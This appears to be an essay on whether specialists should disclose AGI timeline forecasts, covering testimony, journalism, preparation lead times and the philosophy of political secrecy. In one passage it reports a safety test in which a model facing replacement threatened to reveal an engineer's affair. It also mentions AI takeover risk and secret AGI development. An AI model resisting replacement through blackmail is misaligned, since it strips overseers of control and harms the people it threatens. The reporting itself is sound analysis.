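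Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told senators that the largest disconnect between AI insiders and the public concerned AGI. Policymakers often treated it as science fiction or a marketing ploy, whereas the companies' scientists and engineers took it seriously as a goal. Many of them thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three. Toner gave no forecast of her own and said she did not know how long society had to prepare. She argued that even if the shortest estimates were wrong, the possibility of AGI called for "significant preparatory action now", and that transparency rules would help lawmakers notice and respond to later advances.

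Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, estimated that somebody could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that the team responsible for controlling future AI systems no longer existed, and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders argued that a company whose technology endangers everybody should not decide alone how to reduce the danger, and that the public and scientists must take part. This is almost exactly the fifth premise of the democratic-preparedness argument.

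The security claims were probably more useful to a sceptical senator than the three-year forecast, because Congress could ask OpenAI about access controls immediately, but nobody could check the forecast until 2027.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records the senators' reactions. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said, and that these witnesses had less of one. Before Toner spoke, Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, said that human-level AI was now "very far from science fiction" and that the latest prediction was one to three years. Toner had presented that estimate as the view of some insiders, at the short end of a range that extended to 20 years.

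In October, a writer in Time used the hearing to argue that Washington should take AGI seriously. The writer said the government should be able to see what companies are building, so that AGI does not catch society unprepared. The writer also appealed to legitimacy, saying the public "must be informed and involved" because AGI could affect everybody. The article cited a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which most Americans expected AGI within five years. On that evidence, the public found the idea less surprising than Congress did, though many respondents may have been thinking of something much weaker than AGI.

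### A minister, a columnist and a chief executive

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, told a defence audience that losing control of advanced AI, and particularly of AGI, would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). His evidence came partly from the government's own scientists, who had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tested. He gave no date for AGI.

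Kyle's reason was preparation, which he treated as a matter of national security. He announced that the government's AI Security Institute would test models from any country, and that the UK would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. He also dismissed "doomsayers", promised that testing would not keep products off the market, and called on democracies to maintain their leadership in AI. The speech combined Karnofsky's caution and competition frames. Campos had feared what defence ministries would do once they heard about AGI, and Kyle was telling them about both its dangers and the rewards of leading in it.

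A month later the argument reached readers of the New York Times. Its columnist Ezra Klein published an interview with Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden administration's AI adviser. Soon afterwards Klein's colleague Kevin Roose wrote *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, which also appeared in the Oman Observer as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. Roose expected at least one company to claim in 2026 or 2027, or possibly in 2025, that it had built AGI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, told him it had become a near-consensus that AGI would probably arrive within the decade. Roose wrote that few people outside the San Francisco Bay Area had even heard of AGI.

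Roose wanted people to prepare, and he thought this reason for speaking out would still apply if AGI arrived in 2036. He worried that most people would not notice powerful AI until it had taken their job or harmed someone they loved, much as people had recognized the risks of social media only once the companies were too entrenched to change. He had no secret information. He reported what engineers, investors and researchers were telling him, and readers had to trust his judgement of those sources. The scenario *AI 2027* reached some of the same readers; Kokotajlo described it to the Times that May in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

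At the end of May, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he urged companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. He said the makers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

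Besides making this appeal to honesty, Amodei argued that warnings would help people prepare. He thought that successfully warning workers would, by itself, leave them slightly better off, and he hoped that data on how different occupations used Anthropic's models would help policymakers. He also suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. His concern was partly political because he believed that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create.

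Other AI executives had voiced the same fear about jobs to Axios, but only in private. Axios thought that chief executives were afraid to discuss the subject in public, and that the government said little because it worried about losing ground to China or frightening workers.

### A warning or an advertisement?

Amodei's warning came a few days after Anthropic released a new model, and he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting it. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) called him a salesman with an interest in making his product seem inevitable and frighteningly powerful. Amodei cited no research for the 50 percent figure.

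The CNN writer also asked a labour economist, Aaron Sojourner, about a scenario with 10 percent annual economic growth and 20 percent of people out of work. Sojourner said this would require a 30 percent jump in labour productivity. If unemployment rises from about 4 to 20 percent, roughly a sixth of workers lose their jobs, and the rest must each produce about 30 percent more for total output to rise by 10 percent. Productivity grew by only 2 to 3 percent when computers spread in the 1980s and 1990s.

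Journalists faced a similar complaint. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), the technology critic Max Read argued that "AGI" has no agreed, measurable definition and that reporters who announce its arrival help the companies raise money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise describes how the term has become central to the companies' marketing. Read accepted that AI was powerful and important, but he wanted journalists to report on what it was already doing, in words the industry had not chosen. He also noted that employers and investors were excited to hear that AI would cut labour costs. A warning about jobs reaches them as well as workers, and could encourage the layoffs it predicts.

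Altman's earlier case for releasing ChatGPT was an even clearer example of preparation coinciding with profit. In 2023, according to City Journal's *Something Like Fire*, he described the release as a necessary public service, because people needed time to reckon with a powerful new intelligence before it remade their lives. This is partly right, since people do learn from trying a capable system. But the release also won OpenAI customers and started the commercial race. A developer could justify almost any product launch this way.

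Roose conceded that executives might exaggerate but replied, as García Martínez did to parliamentarians, that people with less to gain agreed with them. He named Hinton, Buchanan and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist. Former employees such as Saunders had said much the same. Hinton also welcomed the developers' own warnings. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reported that he was pleased that Anthropic was speaking publicly about the dangers of its technology.

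This reply is good evidence that the warnings were sincere, but weaker evidence that the forecasts were right. Former employees formed their expectations among the same colleagues as the people still running the companies, and with access to much the same unreleased systems, so their agreement with Amodei is not fully independent. Some outside voices also had financial interests. Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, launched an AGI investment fund alongside *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essays calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

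An official who doubts a speaker's sincerity can ask whether the speaker has provided anything that others can check. Saunders did so when he described OpenAI's security, and Anthropic did so when it released Claude 4 and disclosed a troubling test result. Testers had given the model emails suggesting that it would soon be replaced, along with evidence that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose him. Amodei gave a figure for lost jobs but no calculation that an economist could examine. He pointed out that the tax he proposed was against his own economic interest, which counts in his favour, though proposing a tax is much weaker evidence of sincerity than paying one.

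A year later, at an event in New York in May 2026, Amodei sounded more hopeful. He suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will concentrate on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. By the same logic, cheaper legal work might create so much demand that lawyers keep their jobs. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause great disruption. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that new evidence might have changed Amodei's mind, or that his earlier warnings might have become too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

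Outsiders cannot tell which is true. Anyone who claims a duty to be honest about a forecast should also explain the reasons for any change to it, so that the public can tell a correction from a change in marketing.

### From permission to duty

In 2023 most people who spoke out worried about whether they could, because a warning might do more harm than good, colleagues might ridicule them, or they might have to leave their jobs first. The employees who signed the 2024 letter were still asking companies for permission to speak out. Leahy and Alfour had already called candour a duty, but many of their readers resisted. By May 2025 the head of a frontier developer was saying that his own industry had that duty, and Kokotajlo was arguing that developers should not build AGI in secret. The next month AGI came up at a hearing in the House of Representatives.

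An advocate who claims that people may disclose short timelines only has to show that disclosure isn't too harmful, but one who claims that they must has to explain why others can demand it. Saunders's explanation was that the companies were imposing a risk on everyone. That makes the duty strongest for developers, who create the risk and have private information about it. An academic who expects AGI soon from reading published papers has imposed no risk and is hiding no evidence, so only something like Leahy and Alfour's general duty of honesty would require the academic to speak.

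The change also affected who had to justify their choice. Campos had treated silence as the default for people with short timelines, at least while governments knew little, so anyone who wanted to go public needed a good reason. If there is a duty to speak, anyone who keeps quiet needs the reason instead. Fear of a race might still be good enough, but it would have to outweigh what the public loses by not knowing. Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused of the most conspicuous silence, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*.

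Politicians were slower to speak. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares went to Capitol Hill to warn lawmakers about human extinction from AI. He told the columnist Maureen Dowd that some were sympathetic but would not say so in public because they worried about sounding crazy. Dowd (2025), in *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, added that Silicon Valley had put more than $200 million into political groups that would campaign against politicians who stood in its way.

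## What can a government or a citizen do with early warning?

Early warning helps a government only if something is worth doing before AGI arrives and takes long enough that an early start matters. Premise 4 of the democratic-preparedness argument assumes both. Yet some people who took the warnings most seriously, including former officials, struggled to say what a government should do.

### The interview with Ben Buchanan

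Klein said in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 2025) that people from AI companies and government kept contacting him to say AGI was two or three years away. He believed them and thought the country was unprepared, partly because it wasn't clear what preparing would mean.

His guest Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, disliked the term AGI and wasn't sure that any system would fully meet its definition within four years, but he expected something close to it. He pointed out that the Defense Department had paid for most of the revolutionary technologies of the past century, such as nuclear weapons and GPS, so the government had understood them and could influence their direction. Private companies were paying for AI, so the government didn't have that understanding or influence by default.

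According to Buchanan, the companies seldom lobbied him for particular policies. They told the White House that AI was coming much sooner than officials there thought and that they should get ready. The closest the companies came to a specific request was asking for more electricity. So at least one part of the government had early warning, whether or not Congress did.

Klein asked what the White House had done with the early warning, especially about jobs. He described 19-year-olds studying marketing who might graduate to find new firms employing one person to oversee seven AI systems. Buchanan said that officials had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024. But they did not expect the problem to arrive during Biden's term, and any serious response would need Congress, which was not going to act, so the talks were more of an intellectual exercise than a policy one. Klein replied that policies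 begin as intellectual exercises, and that he would at least like to see some ideas ready to use. Both men doubted that retraining was the answer. Buchanan also disliked the idea of a universal basic income, because he thought people need something to do each day that gives them meaning.

Klein described a conversation he kept having. Somebody tells him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history will arrive in two or three years, he asks what to do, and "then things get a little hazy". The Biden administration had kept almost everything voluntary. It firmly required only that the leading companies share their safety test results, which some chief executives reckoned took one employee a day. Klein asked why, if AGI mattered so much, nobody could explain what to do about it, except perhaps control chip exports.

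Buchanan answered that officials should understand what a policy will do before they adopt it. He saw no contradiction in expecting transformative AI soon and having no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He considered export controls unusual because they were a robustly good step the government could take early. He argued that they slowed China down, and that the United States could use its lead to work on safety and on coordination, possibly with China. Klein thought that cutting off a rival's chip supply was antagonistic and might make the rival compete harder. Buchanan replied that the administration had also opened a dialogue on AI with China, and that he had flown to Geneva for it.

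The administration had also set up the AI Safety Institute so that the next team, whoever it was, would inherit some experts and a working relationship with the companies. That team could then decide whether voluntary testing should become mandatory.

This is a good defence of building institutions, because an institution can respond to events that nobody foresaw. It works less well for jobs. Nobody knew what the disruption would look like, but officials could have drafted responses to several possibilities without a vote in Congress.

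Ten days later, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who had once worked for Klein, discussed the same interview in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025). He observed that many people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that meant.

By then the economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda*, had already asked Klein himself how the federal government should prepare for AGI, and had suggested laying people off. Klein said the government should first decide what it wanted AI to do. If AI proposes many more promising drugs, for example, clinical trials will become the bottleneck, so the government should make it easier to find animals and volunteers for testing. He also wanted agencies to be able to hire, fire and reorganize more freely, but he wanted to see AI doing the work before they dismissed anybody. These proposals were specific, but they were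 mostly about benefiting from AI rather than protecting people from it.

Others have since written more ambitious plans. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, sets out detailed policies for delaying superintelligence. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. But both plans need rival governments to cooperate, and an official who wants to know what to do right away cannot carry out either.

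### How long preparations take

Independent testing of AI models depends on people who could earn far more at an AI company. Klein told Cowen that some federal hires had taken a long time because agencies needed exemptions to pay them more. In November 2024, about a year after the government announced it, the US AI Safety Institute published its first results from testing a model before release. That is fast for a new public body, but the testing relied on the companies' consent.

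Governments can impose export controls quickly, but the controls take longer to work. The Biden administration introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. More than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the American stock market with a system that seemed to need far fewer chips than its rivals. Buchanan said that DeepSeek had bought some of its chips legally and apparently smuggled others. He still thought the controls were working, because DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to advanced chips, rather than money or talent, as the company's biggest obstacle.

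AI developers need several years to put strong security in place. On a scale devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, a developer at Security Level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. IFP, an American think tank, judged that the United States was years away from this level and proposed a national programme lasting two to three years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warned in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that keeping the level within reach by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". Developers have to construct secure buildings, and chip makers need years to add security features, so developers must approach them while they are still designing the chip. In 2026 the US standards agency was still drafting its security framework for AI data centres and invited comments until 25 September, according to *A New Framework for AI Data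 Center Security*.

A legislature can grant emergency powers in weeks. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But legislators would probably need a year or more to write a careful law setting out who may order a computing cluster to shut down, on what evidence, and how the owner can appeal. A hasty law might give the government powers that it keeps long after the emergency.

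Unemployment insurance has a similar problem. In March 2020 Congress increased benefits within weeks, but it gave every claimant the same extra $600 a week because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a share of each worker's former wages. States often need several years to replace such systems. Retraining is also slow, because someone has to predict which jobs will still exist when the course ends, and then design the course, before workers can take it.

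Workers may have more time than the arrival date of AGI suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that even an extraordinarily intelligent system might at first resemble a brilliant new graduate with no experience. He thought the system could take from six months to 20 years to become as competent as a senior employee, depending on the job.

An international agreement on AI would need a way for each side to check that the others were complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that this could be possible for AI development in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort and special hardware. It treats simpler agreements as verifiable with existing hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many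 of the technologies. Diplomats would also need time to negotiate, but they could do so while the engineers worked.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a preparation takes exactly three years, as IFP's security programme might. The table uses invented probabilities to represent what an official might have believed in January 2023.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Ready if work starts in January 2023? | Ready if work starts in January 2026? |
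|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0% | No | No |
| 2024 | 1% | No | No |
| 2025 | 4% | No | No |
| 2026 | 5% | Yes | No |
| 2027 | 10% | Yes | No |
| 2028 | 15% | Yes | No |
| 2029 | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| 2030 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Later or never | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| **Chance of being ready** | | **95%** | **65%** |

A government that starts in January 2023 finishes at the end of 2025, and is ready unless AGI has arrived by then. One that starts in January 2026 finishes at the end of 2028. The delay lowers the chance of being ready by 30 percentage points, which is the probability that AGI arrives in 2026, 2027 or 2028. More generally, if AGI arrives in year T, and preparation starts at the beginning of year s and takes d years, the chance of being ready is P(T ≥ s + d). A delay lowers this chance by the probability that AGI arrives between the earlier finishing date and the later one.

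An official deciding in January 2026 would also know that AGI had not arrived in the previous three years. This raises the late starter's chance slightly, to 65 out of 95, or 68 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the official gives AGI only a 1 percent chance of arriving in each year, an early start has a 97 percent chance of success and a late one 94 percent, so waiting makes little difference. Waiting also makes little difference when preparations are quick. With the probabilities in the table, a government that waits until January 2026 to begin a six-month task still has a 92.5 percent chance of finishing in time, if AGI is equally likely to arrive in either half of that year.

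Early warning is therefore most useful for slow preparations, and only if AGI is fairly likely to arrive within the years that an early start would save. The example also assumes that a government starts work as soon as it is warned. According to Buchanan, the Biden White House had been discussing the effect on jobs since 2023, but the administration left office in January 2025 without a plan to deal with it.

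### Steps worth taking at any date

Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a government can begin with steps it would not regret if the forecast proved wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a September 2025 forum at the US Capitol where participants discussed such "no-regrets" actions.

Some preparations for AGI would be useful even if it is not near. Governments could hire people who can test AI models, since the current models need testing anyway. Better computer systems for unemployment insurance would help in any recession. Much of the security work would also be useful, because other states already have reason to steal the models, and IFP argued that developing the security tools would not by itself slow AI down. These steps partly answer the AI Now Institute's complaint that talk of AGI gives governments an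 excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use.

The value of other steps depends on when AGI arrives. IFP expected a full-scale data centre at the highest security level to cost tens of billions of dollars. If AGI arrived in 2045, much of the centre's equipment would be obsolete, and a government that had steered millions of people away from office work would have deprived them of 20 years of good careers.

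Export controls are also partly a bet, although Buchanan called them robustly good. Campos, writing soon after the first controls, expected China to try harder than ever to make its own chips. If China succeeds in 2035, the delay from the controls will have been useful only if AGI arrived before then or the United States used the time well.

A government can often do the slow part of a preparation early and postpone the expensive or disruptive part. A task force that includes Thiergart and colleagues wants developers to be able to switch to the highest security level within six months of choosing to. That would shorten the example's three-year preparation to six months, so the developer could wait for better evidence before accepting the inconvenience of tighter security. IFP similarly proposed a feasibility study and small pilot projects before anyone built a full-scale secure data centre.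 Legislators could also draft emergency powers and rehearse their use without passing them.

People can expect superintelligence and still want governments to wait. Dean Ball, Kokotajlo's co-author on disclosure, told Wiblin that there was an 80 to 90 percent chance of general superintelligence within 20 years, but that most proposals for governing it were premature because rules written before the problem takes shape could lock in a bad outcome. This is a strong argument against detailed early regulation but a weak one against hiring testers or protecting models from theft. Ball himself favours building several layers of technical defences.

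### Is national policy too slow?

Campos doubted that national governments could do much good if AGI arrived before 2030, because advocacy and legislation take years. In a discussion with readers, Campos described another obstacle that would remain even with an earlier start. Campos thought that only strong rules would reduce the danger much, such as a requirement to isolate the most advanced models from outside networks during training, but that governments act ambitiously only when few people are watching. Once an issue attracts attention, in this view, they do the least that will satisfy voters and powerful interests. If so, telling the public about AGI could make good policy less likely.

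One reader replied that a government can influence AI without its own Apollo programme, by funding, regulating and directing private companies. The reader compared AI to cyber weapons, where the major states ended up directing the largest attacks even though people in the late 1990s expected the private sector to lead. The European Union's draft AI Act already included requirements for general-purpose AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight. Campos accepted that the EU might do something ambitious, since it is less exposed to voters' daily worries, but doubted that the United States would follow.

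Another reader objected to planning around a single date, because moving the midpoint of a forecast by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. The reader thought it better to ask which strategies would have helped if AGI arrived in 2030. Campos agreed that large funders should consider the whole range of dates, but thought that individuals and small organizations had to pick one and work towards it.

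The example shows how much the "too slow" objection depends on when work begins. In the table, AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2030. When it does, a government that started in 2023 is ready 90 percent of the time, and one that started in 2026 only 30 percent. Slowness is therefore a reason to tell governments earlier, unless they are so slow that even an early warning would not help.

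The objection is strongest for steps that need new laws. Buchanan's experience with jobs is a good example. He thought Congress would not act, so his colleagues did not prepare any legislation. The objection is weaker for steps that officials can take under existing powers. The government imposed the 2022 chip controls without a new law or a public campaign, two months before Campos wrote.

### What should a student do?

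Citizens can use early warning to decide what to study, how much to borrow and which career to enter. These choices also have long lead times. Many American students have recently changed their minds about one of these choices.

The number of students in four-year computer science degrees rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell again in fall 2026, by 12.4 percent at four-year institutions, 12.3 percent at two-year institutions and 10.4 percent among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent, and enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2 percent at four-year institutions. Some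 students seem to be choosing health care, the field Klein raised when he asked Buchanan, sceptically, whether all the displaced workers were going to become nurses.

The fall in computing enrolment may have causes other than AI. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, note that only about 46 percent of institutions had submitted data, and that new caps on graduate student loans took effect this academic year. The caps can't explain the fall among undergraduates. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, told Michigan Public (2026) that the previous year's decline in computing was due partly to a drop in international students and partly to AI. Graduate programmes fell most that year, by 14 percent according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which is consistent with the loss of international students. In fall 2026 undergraduate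 programmes fell slightly more than graduate ones, so the loss of international students explains that fall less well. Technology companies had also been cutting jobs, and students may have reacted to the layoffs whether or not AI caused them.

Even students who left computing because of AI may have believed only that AI would write most code, without thinking about AGI. The National Student Clearinghouse found in fall 2025 that students were staying in science and technology but choosing more applied, data-focused and health-related programmes. Moving from programming to data analysis is a poor way to prepare for AGI, which would threaten both jobs equally. The figures show that young people respond to news about AI and jobs within a few years, but not that anybody acted on a forecast of AGI.

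It's also unclear what they should have done with an earlier warning. According to MarketWatch, Damia Sargent began a computer science degree in Utah in 2023, graduated in 2026, and now works as a fast-food cashier while she looks for a job as a web developer and pays off $96,000 of student debt. A warning in 2023 that AI would soon write code might have helped her. But as late as March 2025, Klein, who was convinced that AGI was close, expected marketing graduates to suffer but wasn't convinced that software engineers would, because cheaper software might greatly increase demand. The head of Sargent's old college now thinks that falling enrolment could eventually cause a shortage of qualified graduates.

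A forecast of AGI is therefore a poor guide to which subject to study, but more useful for deciding how much time and money to spend on studying it. A student who thinks AGI may be near has a reason to prefer a cheaper or shorter course, and to be wary of a large loan that they could repay only by getting one kind of job.

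## Do citizens have a right to be told, or is briefing officials enough?

After a confidential briefing, ministers could hire model testers, pay for secure data centres and draft emergency powers without telling the public why they were in a hurry. Fewer rivals would also learn that AGI may be near.

According to premise 5 of the democratic-preparedness argument, people exposed to a large risk have a claim to know about it and to influence the decisions that create it, so briefing officials alone would not be enough. Philosophers have defended versions of this view since the eighteenth century, but the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought some good policies work only if the public never hears of them.

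### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political secrecy. Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general rule the person is following, is incompatible with being made public. One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one whose territory divides its own. The large state cannot announce this because its smaller neighbours would unite against it, and Kant took that as a sign that the plan was unjust.

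The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes several problems with the test. Passing it does not make a maxim just, because a despot whom nobody can resist can safely announce almost anything. Failing it is not clear proof of injustice. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the raid would fail, but it would still be just. The police could pass the test by stating a broader maxim, such as "surprise criminals when there is no other way to catch them". But almost any secret policy might pass if its defenders stated it broadly enough, and Kant did not explain how broad a maxim should be.

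Reticence about AGI has the same problem. Anyone could openly advise specialists not to spread information that would do more harm than good. But publicly advising them to hide short timelines from legislators because legislators would react badly would be self-defeating, since any legislator who heard the advice would ask for the forecasts. Campos published advice close to this, and it could work only while few officials read the post.

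The philosopher David Luban suggested that if publicity would defeat a policy, this counts against the policy only when the people who would defeat it have at least partly good moral grounds. Citizens who demanded a say after hearing about AGI would have such grounds, while a defence ministry that rushed to build it first would have much weaker ones. On Luban's reading, Kant's test counts against hiding short timelines from the public but not clearly against hiding them from generals. In practice, a specialist can't tell the public without also telling generals, who can read the same news.

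Kant also had an affirmative principle, which approves of maxims that need publicity to succeed. A blog post on Kant's political philosophy, *Affirmative principle of publicity* (2009), argues that this principle matters more than the negative test, which cannot ensure justice by itself. Some preparations for AGI need publicity. Workers can't retrain for a change that nobody has told them about, and a plan for shutting down computing clusters in an emergency would work better if their owners had already seen it. But the principle gives no reason to publicise a preparation that works equally well in private, such as guarding a data centre.

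### Who is entitled to a say?

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defend a democracy in which citizens and officials owe one another reasons for the laws they support. They give a central place to publicity, the principle that officials should state their reasons in public and release the information people need to judge them. They allow governments to keep secrets, provided that citizens can openly debate which kinds of secret are acceptable. They also distinguish shallow secrets, where people know the government is hiding something, from deep secrets, where people don't know there is anything to ask about.

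A confidential briefing on AGI could become either kind. If a government announces that it has assessed the prospect of AGI and explains why part of the assessment must stay classified, citizens can argue about that decision. But if ministers believe AGI may be three years away and describe their new data centres as ordinary protection against theft, voters would judge the spending at the next election without knowing its purpose.

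Elected officials represent the public, so citizens can leave most decisions to them without reading every briefing paper. The main difficulty with briefing officials alone is that citizens can't hold them to account without knowing roughly what they knew and did. Officials also need to hear how voters react to a risk, and they can't if voters don't know the risk exists.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin addressed the prior question of who should take part in a decision. A common answer, the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests the decision affects should have a say. Goodin pointed out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what is decided. A developer's decision to build AGI may affect everyone alive, while a decision not to build it affects few people outside the company. Outsiders would therefore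 gain a right to take part only after the developer had made the choice they wanted to influence. Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for large decisions includes nearly everybody in the world.

Goodin's version gives premise 5 a firm basis because people's claim depends on what might happen to them, so nobody has to prove first that AGI is coming. Taken literally, though, it would also give people in Nigeria and China a vote on the rules for companies in California, which is far more than most advocates of disclosure want. Goodin recognised that a worldwide electorate was impractical and considered substitutes, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or requiring it to compensate them.

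Giving people information is much easier than giving them a vote. Someone in Lagos who reads a published forecast can press the Nigerian government to respond, but they learn nothing from a private briefing in Washington. John Stuart Mill made a related point about elections in 1861, arguing that voters should answer for their choices to people without a vote, who then included all women. People without a vote today include children, who would live with AGI the longest.

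### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

In *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Sidgwick accepted that truthfulness generally makes people happier. But as a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produce overall, so he concluded that lying must sometimes be right. He thought a few well-judged lies may do good, but if everybody learned that lying is sometimes right, the general feeling against it would fade and people would lie far too often. He reasoned that it might therefore be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, or to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another.

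Sidgwick went further. He thought that secrecy can make an action right, and that this opinion should itself stay "comparatively secret". Luban called this view conspiratorial utilitarianism.

Keeping quiet about AGI follows similar reasoning. A forecast that AGI is near may be safe with a cautious researcher but dangerous with a ministry that wants weapons, so the researcher tells only colleagues. People who kept quiet were withholding a forecast rather than a moral rule, so of Sidgwick's doctrine they needed to accept only the view that a well-informed few may decide what everybody else should hear.

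The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to this division and called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. In a society run this way, an elite knows the real reasons for its policies, and everyone else lives by whatever simpler beliefs the elite finds useful. Williams thought such a morality gave no weight to openness between the people who have to live under it.

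de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defended Sidgwick against this criticism. They argue that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do secretly what one could not rightly do or recommend in public. They add that a person can accept this and still feel disapproval of some of its implications. I.e. Williams may have identified something distasteful without showing that it is false.

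Someone who judges actions only by their consequences can therefore reject premise 5 whenever silence does more good than disclosure. But they would still have to show that it does, and Sidgwick's conditions are hard to meet for AGI. His argument requires the secret to stay with people who are better judges than the public. By 2023, companies that expected AGI soon were raising billions of dollars on that basis, so silence kept the forecast from voters but not from the people best placed to build AGI.

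The few people who know the secret may also be biased about whether to share it. A developer that dislikes regulation has an obvious motive to believe that the public would overreact, and outsiders cannot check this belief without learning the secret.

### Does the claim cover forecasts?

Specialists can only forecast when AGI will arrive, and their forecasts often conflict. A person might have a right to the facts about a danger without having a right to hear every expert's guess.

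Medical law is a useful comparison because doctors also deal in probabilities. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Her obstetrician knew that the babies of diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 percent chance of getting stuck at the shoulders, but did not tell her. Serious injury to the baby was much less likely, and the obstetrician believed that women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was usually not in their interests. Montgomery's baby got stuck and was left with severe disabilities.

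The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but they may not use this exception to prevent a choice they consider unwise.

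The court in that case did not accept uncertainty, or the expectation that the patient would react badly, as an excuse for not telling her about the risk. It allowed an exception for harmful disclosures, which resembles the concern about attention hazards, but kept it narrow. The comparison is limited because the obstetrician had statistics from many earlier births, and no such record exists for AGI. Montgomery's choice would also have affected mainly herself and her child, while a government that hears about AGI may respond in a way that endangers other countries. The case therefore supports a duty to disclose uncertain risks, but doesn't show that this duty outweighs harm to third parties.

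A person who discloses a forecast also has to convey its uncertainty. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030 but tells a minister that it is coming by then has misinformed the minister. An honest account would include the probability, the main reasons for it, and how much other experts disagree.

If a company has planned its spending around AGI arriving within three years, that plan is a fact even if the forecast is wrong. When a developer has built a new system and kept it private, its staff know for certain something that outsiders can only predict.

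### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project is about what could happen during that private period. He guessed that in 2025 frontier capabilities were typically announced about 3 to 9 months after they first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash and faster work by competitors, and might privately fear being shut down.

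AGI would also make secrecy easier. Google could not hide Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, or Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, partly because so many employees knew about them. AGI could do much of the research, so fewer people would need to know. A company with AGI would also use it to build more powerful systems, so a delay of a few months in disclosing it could conceal a great deal of progress.

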